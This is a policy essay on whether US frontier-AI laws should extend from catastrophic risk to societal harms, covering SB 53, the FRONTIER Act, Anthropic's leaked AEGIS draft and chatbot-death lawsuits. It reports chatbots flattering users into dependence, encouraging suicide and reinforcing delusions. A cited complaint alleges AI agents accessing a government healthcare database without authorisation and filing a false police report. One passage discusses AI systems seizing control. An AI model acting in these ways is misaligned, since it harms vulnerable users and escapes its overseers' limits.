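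Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wants a federal law on catastrophic risk, but he expects auditors whom AI companies choose and pay to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that Illinois's audits are vulnerable to this because the state lacks the capacity to run a complex auditing programme, whereas a federal agency could license auditors and set minimum requirements. As an example of how little a company can do without such a minimum, he cites Elon Musk's xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in cursory terms.

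A longer and vaguer list of harms would make these problems worse, which is a fair argument for narrow laws. But how well auditors can measure a harm depends little on whether it is catastrophic. Loss of control is very hard to test for, and some societal harms may be easier. An auditor could count how often a model encourages suicide when a simulated user talks about it, though that count might not predict what happens to real people.

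### What can pass

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called it imperfect but the sort of bill that "can actually pass this Congress". Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that both parties have to write the rules on AI because those rules have to survive changes of government. Republicans and Democrats can agree that nobody should get help with a biological weapon, but they are less likely to agree on what counts as extremism or as a threat to public life.

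Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed the much lighter SB 53 a year later. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* attributes the veto to industry lobbying and pressure from national Democratic leaders. SB 53 also attracted support that SB 1047 had lacked. Anthropic endorsed it because it relied on disclosure rather than what the company called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

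This history is weaker evidence for narrow scope than it first appears. SB 1047 also targeted catastrophic harm, though it defined it more broadly than SB 53. The bills differed more in what they required of developers. SB 1047 would have made developers build in a way to shut models down, prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits and created a new state agency. SB 53 dropped all of this. In the part of his veto message that the committee quotes, Newsom objected that SB 1047 was not based on empirical analysis of AI systems. He did not object there to the range of harms it covered. Politics and technology also changed between the two bills, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

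SB 53's passage is also mixed evidence that narrowing a bill's scope helps it pass. The state Senate's 37–0 vote came before the amendments of July 2025, so it was not a vote on the final text. The July version counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and legislators later cut this to a single incident. That suggests that narrowing the scope helped, but they also widened it by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

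So far, a narrow definition of risk has not been enough to win agreement in Congress. Hendrix reports that Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the Obernolte–Trahan draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Civil society groups and labour unions mainly attacked the draft's preemption of state laws. Bullock thinks child safety advocates would probably support the draft or become neutral if it clearly displaced only the states' frontier laws. If he is right, a narrow bill can win votes, but only if it overrides a similarly narrow set of state laws.

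The prospects for AI legislation also change quickly, so a broader bill with no chance of passing one year may have one the next. In a July comment quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Bullock told his readers that a bipartisan bill as serious as the FRONTIER Act would have been a "pipe dream" not long before. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites Semafor's report that a resignation at Anthropic had largely motivated the Senate bill by Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz.

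### Too weak even against catastrophe

Some of the sharpest critics of these laws accept their scope but think they make developers do too little about the dangers they cover. According to ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the Obernolte–Trahan draft for its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it too weak to justify overriding state laws.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes a similar complaint about SB 53. The act does not itself require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it discovers in a model already in use. A company can also drop a promise in its framework by publishing a new version. ARI also objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, no minimum standard for the frameworks and no emergency powers. It calls the act a good first step but "woefully inadequate"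 as a federal standard.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced later, includes some version of everything ARI found missing, yet it defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as California does. Legislators can therefore make a law much stronger without covering any new kind of harm.

Anthropic's AEGIS draft provoked a fiercer dispute of this kind when it leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the draft would make it hard to stop a dangerous model. The federal court deciding whether to suspend the model would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider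 the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also prevent states from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes at length Calvin's conclusion that the bill would leave people less protected from catastrophe than they are now.

Bullock is milder, and prefers some of the draft's provisions to the FRONTIER Act's, including those on auditors' access to information. But he criticises the draft for not requiring the government to license auditors and for giving officials almost no power to make rules. He also thinks there is a respectable reason to limit the government's emergency powers, because a president might abuse them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from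 Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

Cimino replied that the draft's risk thresholds came directly from California law, that they did not affect companies' liability, and that it was probably time to reconsider them. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will revise the draft. Cimino is right about the numbers but overlooks how their function differs. California's threshold helps determine which risks a company must write about and assess, while the one in Anthropic's draft also determines when the government may ask a court to stop a model. A figure that is tolerable in a disclosure law may therefore be too high for an emergency power. Lowering it would strengthen the law against biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control,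 but the law would still not cover a chatbot that encouraged suicides.

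## The case for bringing societal harms into frontier laws

The most popular chatbots have so many users that even a very rare harm could hurt more people than a terrorist attack. Current American definitions of catastrophic risk would exclude that harm, which is the simplest argument for widening frontier laws.

### Rare harms among a billion users

Suppose a model has 1.2 billion weekly users and, over a year, conversations with it seriously injure one user in a million, for instance by encouraging suicide attempts. That comes to 1,200 people, about 24 times the casualty threshold. But a single-incident test would count none of them because each injury is a separate incident. It would probably exclude the 200 separate suicides among the invented cases for the same reason. In addition to creating a new route, legislators could add up all the serious injuries that one model causes in a year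 instead of testing each incident separately.

The example assumes a lot. The number of users is invented, though *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites estimates that more than a billion people use some kind of generative AI. If ten companies shared the users equally, each would account for 120 injuries, still above the threshold, but with a hundred companies, each would account for only 12. The period matters too, because one user in a million per week would mean more than 62,000 people a year.

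The biggest assumption is that the conversations caused the injuries. Suppose that the 1,200 people died, and that ten in every 100,000 users would have taken their own lives that year without any chatbot. Among 1.2 billion users that is 120,000 deaths, so the chatbot would have raised the total by 1%. Chance alone moves a total of that size by only a few hundred, so the extra deaths would stand out if researchers knew the baseline exactly, but they don't. A true baseline of 10.1 per 100,000 instead of 10 would account for all 1,200 deaths.

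Users may also differ from other people in age, country or loneliness. Chalkidis and Søgaard, who want more regulation, concede that most studies in this field survey people only once and rely on what they report about themselves, which makes it hard to separate a chatbot's effect from problems the user already had. Even a good measurement of how many users are in crisis would not show how many of those crises the chatbot caused.

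This reply is a strong objection to a law that punishes a company once deaths pass a set number, but a much weaker one to a duty to assess and report. Current laws make developers plan for pathogens that nobody has released, so they don't require proof from past deaths. A developer can also avoid much of the baseline problem by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of a model and comparing how often each group shows signs of crisis. Outsiders can't run that experiment, which is a reason to put the duty on the company.

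A chatbot might also prevent more suicides than it causes. That would be a good reason not to ban it, but it wouldn't justify ignoring the deaths. Drug regulators collect reports of deaths from medicines that save far more people than they kill, because the reports help identify the patients at risk.

### Traits that come from training

Lori Trahan would leave development to federal law and products to the states, but the two categories overlap. Some of the traits that make a chatbot dangerous to a vulnerable person also originate in development.

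*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2026) describes how this happens with flattery. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of individual responses. Raters tend to reward warmth and agreement, so the model learns to supply them, but raters never see the months of conversation in which constant agreement might do harm. The tendency to flatter is in the weights before any customer uses the model, so a small company that builds a companion app on it inherits the tendency. The developer can change this for everyone at once, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o.

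Ifländer and colleagues use the term "affective safety" for risks that exist because humans are emotional beings. They stress that these harms often build up without any single message being wrong. Their example is a teenager who died by suicide after a recommendation system supplied more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content. A filter that checks one item at a time is a poor defence against harm that accumulates this way. They also cite an analysis of more than 391,000 messages in which chatbots flattered users in over 70% of their replies. The messages all came from the conversations of people who had had bad experiences, so the figure may be too high for ordinary users.

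Besides training, Ifländer and colleagues blame personas designed to foster emotional dependence and apps that make it harder to leave. The company that runs the app makes those choices, and it may not be the company that developed the model. So a frontier law could address training, one important cause of these harms, but it would not replace rules for chatbot products.

Ifländer and colleagues don't propose simply adding a line to a frontier law. They think existing frameworks are too narrow or too shallow, and that extending them won't work because gradual emotional harms need their own rules and tests. Defenders of separate laws could cite this argument. But Ifländer and colleagues also complain that laws on companion chatbots miss general-purpose models, and frontier laws already regulate the companies that develop those models.

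### What companies choose to work on

Chalkidis and Søgaard doubt that companies will encourage users to spend less time with their chatbots on their own initiative, because doing so would lose them traffic and probably money. They suggest measures such as time limits for heavy users, and argue that regulation is necessary because technical fixes have no commercial appeal.

Chalkidis and Søgaard also tried to measure the neglect of psychological harms. Of about 18,000 papers published at leading AI conferences in 2025, more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety in some form, but a keyword search found only ten on threats to cognition or mental health. Company documents for seven families of models covered cybersecurity and weapons much more than dependence. The likely reasons they list include that psychological harm is hard to detect early and that companies prioritize risks that regulations cover.

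If they are right about regulation, the harms a frontier law covers will affect what safety teams study. But they acknowledge that their explanations rest heavily on their own perception, and a keyword search of titles and abstracts will miss some work. Frontier laws also can't have caused much of the imbalance, because Newsom signed the first of them only in late September 2025.

Their other main concern is deskilling, the gradual loss of an ability that people stop practising because a machine does the work. They cite a study in which doctors became worse at colonoscopies after continuous use of AI assistance. The AI was a specialised image-recognition tool, not a frontier model, so even a frontier law that mentioned deskilling would not have covered it.

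### Psychological harm without systemic harm

One worry about widening these laws is that there may be no natural place to stop. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) suggests a boundary for safety engineering, the discipline behind safe aircraft and nuclear plants. The paper isn't about frontier laws, but legislators could use the same boundary. Safety engineers have traditionally tried to prevent physical harm to people, property and the environment. Fearnley and colleagues would add psychological harm but leave out systemic harm, such as discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms.

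Their main reason is that engineers can't detect systemic harms by testing a model's outputs, because these harms depend on politics, culture and the economy as well as on the technology, and may take many years to appear. There is also a risk that "safety" will come to mean everything desirable. Fearnley and colleagues quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine that the agency protecting American workers from injury also had to prevent workplace discrimination.

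They argue that psychological harm is more manageable because researchers already have ways of measuring distress and collect a lot of data on mental health. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also provides a legal precedent by defining harm as "physical or psychological".

Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm broadly, as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which includes passing frustration. They rely on an assessor to remove trivial cases later, when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. That may suit an engineer, but a developer with 72 hours to report an incident would need a clearer test, such as whether the user needed hospital treatment.

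They illustrate the assessment with a bow-tie diagram. The engineer puts an unwanted event in the middle, in this case a chatbot producing toxic content. Causes go on the left, such as too little monitoring, and consequences go on the right, such as severe distress. The engineer then adds controls on both sides, such as adversarial testing to prevent the event and limits on use to reduce the damage.

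This works well when there is an event to put in the middle, such as a chatbot telling a user to die, but less well for the gradual harms that concern Ifländer and colleagues, such as dependence.

Radicalisation falls partly on each side of the boundary. A person who comes to support violence may feel no distress, and may even feel better for having found a cause. Any attack that follows physically harms other people, while the effect on politics is systemic. Under this proposal, a safety law would clearly cover psychological destabilisation but would probably cover radicalisation only as a cause of violence.

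### Harms that add up to a catastrophe

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) makes a case for taking systemic harms seriously, arguing that several lesser harms could together produce an existential catastrophe. He defines this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which would include human extinction or a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

Bales argues that AI will cause several separate harms, including disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and the concentration of wealth. He claims that these harms will interact, making the total much worse than the sum of the parts. For example, if disinformation and unemployment each did ten units of harm alone, the two together might do fifty. He also claims that the total could be large enough to cause a catastrophe or to be one.

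Harms interact mainly because some of them weaken society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which makes a country harder to govern. Repeated cyberattacks use up money and staff, much as Covid left British health services with little spare capacity. Wealthy people can buy protection from many of these problems, so they have less reason to solve them, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problems are. A country weakened in these ways might fail to stop a small group, or AI systems themselves, from taking control, even if it could have stopped them ten years earlier.

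*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that present harms from AI could make other existential risks worse. If so, laws aimed at catastrophe leave out one way a catastrophe could happen, because they are written as if it would arrive in a single incident.

Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to explore. He deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong, and mostly sets aside the benefits of AI and the ways one harm might reduce another. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. His paper therefore does not show how likely a polycrisis is.

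The argument is also hard to turn into a duty for a developer. No company can predict how its model will interact with its rivals' models, the labour market and several elections over twenty years. Taxes and competition law would probably reduce inequality more than a safety framework would. The government could collect the evidence instead of developers, as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill proposes for some of these harms. Bales's list of harms leaves out dependence and delusion, so his argument supports a broad view of societal harm more than it supports rules on chatbots and mental health.

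### Covering both kinds of harm, or changing the subject

Bales and Fearnley want people to worry about more kinds of harm without worrying less about disasters. Other critics think the focus on catastrophe is a mistake. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and act on the risks AI already posed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to that editorial and similar views, asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

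Critics who want the law to cover both catastrophic and societal harms would keep SB 53 and broaden its definition of risk, while those who reject the catastrophic focus would have little reason to want the law at all. The second position has become harder to defend since 2023, because the actual risks of AI now include agents that break into other companies' systems. The editorial was also about existential risk, whereas the American laws start at just over fifty casualties, so someone who thinks talk of human extinction is fanciful could still support them.

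Open hostility between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is rare in academic work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as confrontational. A paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score, so the high share of disengaged papers may reflect little more than specialisation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn, though, that when researchers in the two fields don't engage with each other, both can miss problems that involve both fields. A likely example is a chatbot that talks a troubled user into an attack, since this involves both mental health and public security.

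### Does concern about catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

Some critics make the stronger claim that attention to catastrophe comes at the expense of present harms. If they are right, a narrow frontier law leaves out those harms and also makes it less likely that anyone will deal with them.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one version of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today. In this version, the talk increases hype and investment in AI, which in turn distract from that harm. Both steps are doubtful. The success of ChatGPT may have caused the investment as well as the fear of extinction, and more investment need not reduce attention to harm. The paper does accept that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

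The best direct evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, a second read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant those outcomes would be.

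| Effect of the existential-risk headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, not significant |
| Perceived likelihood of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | Not reported | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
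| Perceived impact of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | Not reported | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Significance in the table is assessed after a correction for multiple tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% standard three or four of those would look significant by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). It did not reappear in the larger third study, where participants also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

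So a few alarming headlines do not seem to make people care less about present harms. The experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do. They also measured concern mainly with separate ratings, so people could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited budgets. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

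Public opinion might help a broader law pass. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms, including job losses and mental health problems, instead of extinction. This weakens the claim that only a law about catastrophe can win support, though public concern does not always lead to votes in Congress.

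Critics who think attention to catastrophic risks crowds out societal harms can point to government institutes. When the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. Fearnley and colleagues quote the institute's founding document, which mentions the "psychological impacts" of AI systems and their capacity for manipulation.

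In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presented the change as a way to strengthen protection against crime and threats to national security. Kyle wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said he was "deeply concerned" (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

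The American government made a similar change in June 2025. The Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

How much the work itself changed is less clear. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle said that the new name reflected priorities the British team had "always focussed on". Bales cites joint tests of models' biological and cyber capabilities that the two institutes had published in 2024, which gives this claim some support. Kyle's letter also lists fraud and child sexual abuse among the British institute's concerns, which harm people one at a time. The institute therefore moved towards security and crime rather than specifically towards catastrophe.

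These remits are better evidence of what governments choose to do than a survey is, but they are poor evidence of why. A government might have made the same changes to speed up economic growth or avoid arguments about free speech, even if nobody had worried about catastrophe.

State legislation counts against a simple version of the crowding-out claim. California and New York were the first two states to enact frontier laws, and Ifländer and colleagues cite 2025 measures on companion chatbots from both. A state could still give most of its enforcement money and expert staff to catastrophic risk, which counting its statutes would not show.

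## The case for relying on general law and the courts

Some opponents of frontier laws see no need for new duties on developers for either catastrophic or societal harms, because general law already applies to AI companies. A bereaved family can sue over a death, an attorney general can sue over a false promise of safety, and a prosecutor can charge someone who uses a chatbot to plan a murder. These opponents argue that AI-specific rules mainly add costs and threaten free speech.

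### Why existing law might be enough

The Trump administration has often made the argument about cost. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy at an early stage. But the administration doesn't fully hold this view, since the same plan proposed that federal experts test frontier models for national security risks. Among trade groups, the Software and Information Industry Association has warned about the cost of complying with rules that differ by state, and NetChoice, which represents internet companies, has challenged many state internet laws under the First Amendment.

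General law has one clear advantage over frontier laws. It applies without a compute threshold, a list of routes to harm or a minimum number of casualties. A family can sue over a single death, whether the defendant is OpenAI or the maker of a small companion app.

Relying on the courts also lets companies choose their own precautions. Suppose staff review of suicidal conversations would cost a company $5 million a year and prevent two deaths a year for which courts would otherwise award $10 million each. A company that expected to pay those awards would add the review, because it would save a net $15 million a year. If the review prevented only one death every ten years, it would save $1 million a year in damages, a fifth of its cost, and a jury might agree that leaving it out was reasonable. A statute might require the review in both cases.

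This reasoning assumes that the families sue, win and collect. If only one family in ten does, the company expects to pay $2 million a year instead of $20 million and has no financial reason to add a review that would save two lives a year. So the case for relying on general law depends heavily on how hard these lawsuits are to win.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most suits over chatbot deaths claim both strict product liability and negligence. Under strict product liability, a company is liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was careful. Under negligence, it is liable only if it owed the victim a duty of care and acted unreasonably. The law firm McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) uses *Shamblin v. OpenAI* to illustrate the product claims. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT, after an upgrade to the GPT-4o model, caused the mental illness and suicide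 of a 23-year-old user.

Strict liability requires a product, and courts don't usually apply it to services or ideas. A reader who follows bad advice in a book can't normally sue the publisher under strict liability. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that whether a chatbot counts as a product matters because product law is well developed and, in some people's view, highly punitive. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first prominent chatbot death case, Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In the litigation over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026).

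The plaintiff must then show a defect. States use different tests, but a design is usually defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits and a safer design was feasible. A missing warning can also be a defect. Florida alleges in its own suit against OpenAI that ChatGPT's memory feature was on by default and that the free version had no age gate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A jury could compare that design with a version with memory switched off, which might reinforce fewer delusions but would be less useful for ordinary work.

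In a negligence claim, the duty of care is hardest to establish when a user kills someone else, because American law generally doesn't make one person responsible for controlling another. There are exceptions for special relationships, and California courts have held since the 1970s that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. The plaintiffs in the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, say OpenAI should have told the police about the alleged attacker. OpenAI replied in November that a therapist's duty to warn does not apply to it, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026).

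Causation may be the hardest element to prove. The plaintiff has to show that the company's conduct was a real cause of the death and that the link was not too remote. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link, although many make an exception if the defendant brought on the mental state that led to it. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company disputed causation. It said in a filing quoted by Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* that, to the extent anything could be called a cause, Adam's own "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm.

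Population statistics alone would rarely prove causation. If a chatbot raised suicides among its users by 1%, as in the earlier invented example, any particular death would have only about a 1% chance of being one of the extra ones. Civil courts require plaintiffs to show that their claim is more likely true than not, so every family that relied only on these figures would lose, even if its claim was valid. Families therefore need evidence about the individual. Chat logs help a great deal, because few other products leave such a full record of what they did before a death, but even a complete log can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

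### Free speech and platform immunity

A company can also argue that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Conway was "not prepared" to treat the output in *Garcia* as protected speech at that stage of the case. The company could still raise the argument again with more evidence. In the Florida State University litigation, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow has argued that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct. Even if chatbot output is speech, the protection has exceptions, including one for incitement to imminent violence.

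The other defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects Facebook, for example, when a user posts something defamatory. The defence looks weaker for a chatbot, which composes its own sentences, although a company might argue that the model only reworks text written by users and others.

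Social media litigation gives some idea of how courts might handle both defences. The defendants argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred the entire case. In *Order granting and denying in part*, the judge considered the alleged defects separately and allowed claims based on only some of them. A court that did the same with a chatbot might allow a claim about missing parental controls even if it rejected one about the content of a reply.

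In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed Meta's attempt to appeal immediately against rulings that denied it immunity (Nguyen, 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). The decision made the immunity less useful to companies when a trial court rejects their claim to it. A chatbot company that lost on the same point in a federal court in California would probably have to litigate the rest of the case before it could appeal, which would put more pressure on it to settle.

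### The main cases

| Case | Main allegation | Last reported step, to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A companion chatbot app contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; the parties settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicide | A California court coordinated it with similar cases |
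| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusions before he killed his mother and himself | A federal judge let it continue alongside a related state case |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | OpenAI concealed serious dangers of ChatGPT | A federal judge returned it to state court, where Florida sought a temporary injunction |
| Florida State University suits | ChatGPT helped the gunman or failed to recognise the threat | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims |
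| Tumbler Ridge suits | OpenAI failed to alert the police | OpenAI disputed that it had a duty to warn |

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, alleging that her son, Sewell Setzer III, had become harmfully dependent on the company's chatbot characters before his death. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so Judge Conway's ruling did not find that the app had harmed anyone. The ruling allowed Garcia to pursue claims against the company, its founders and Google. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented her, considers this important for future cases in which founders are closely involved in a harmful product.

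The settlement means that no jury will decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, and no appeal court will review Conway's reasoning. Other judges may find her ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegation that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and already used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If proven, this would be strong evidence that a safer design was feasible. OpenAI denies responsibility.

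The Raines opposed having their case coordinated with the others, but the court included it and paused the cases until a trial judge took over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). National Law Review counted twelve cases in February 2026. By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026), which adds that the litigation could last for years. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible. No court appears to have decided by then whether ChatGPT was defective or had caused a death.

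The ruling in *Lyons* was about whether the federal court should stand aside for a similar case in state court, so it is not such a decision, although Hagens Berman, the law firm that brought the case, lists it as "Motion to Dismiss Denied". Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to stand aside in April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would settle every issue. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* gives the same account of his reasons. He also said that federal courts frequently deal with negligence and product liability questions about new technology, which modestly supports the view that existing law can cope.

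Courts have also not ruled on the main issues in the suits over mass shootings. In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI argued in November that established law still did not recognise them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Seven families sued over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in April 2026, and students, teachers and others who were present filed thirty more complaints in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

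### Governments and campaigners as plaintiffs

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The ten counts include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, misrepresentation and public nuisance, which is a claim of unreasonable interference with the rights of the general public. Florida also alleges that OpenAI compressed the safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch before Google. OpenAI moved the suit to federal court in July, and a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The judge ruled on which court should hear the case, not on whether the allegations are true.

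Two weeks later Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. He wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He also wants to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. None of the three state frontier laws requires outside approval before a company develops a model. If Florida won, general law would restrict OpenAI much more than SB 53 does, which would weaken the argument that general law is preferable because it is lighter.

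On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Their attorneys general did not wait for federal AI rules (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and delusions, assisting with violence and giving dangerous medical advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent, and Iowa has a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents.

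Consumer protection law suits this kind of case because the state can show that a safety claim was misleading without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But it mainly regulates the claim, so if a company stopped promising safety and published blunt warnings, a future deception case would be weaker even if the chatbot was just as dangerous. Bernard and Hendrix also point out that nine state courts, counting Florida's, will now consider many of the same questions. They could reach different answers, leaving companies with the same patchwork of rules that trade groups complain about in legislation.

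Campaigners have now tried to apply general law to catastrophic risk itself. In November 2026 four advocacy groups filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They cite the attack on Hugging Face and allege that agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. California's unfair competition law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks some other law, so general law may be more useful to such plaintiffs when there are also specific rules to enforce. The statute also requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard when the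 disaster has not happened.

### What lawsuits do well

Lawsuits can compensate victims, whereas the civil penalties in frontier laws go to the government. The sums in ordinary litigation can also be large enough to influence a company's decisions. According to Tom's Hardware, a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta found 75,000 violations, which at $5,000 each came to $375 million, and the state later won another $567 million to repair the harm to the public. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 from OpenAI for each wilful violation, so 75,000 violations would cost the company up to $750 million. Social media companies also lost a case in California in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those verdicts show that juries will hold technology companies liable for harm to young users, though a case about a chatbot would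 involve different evidence.

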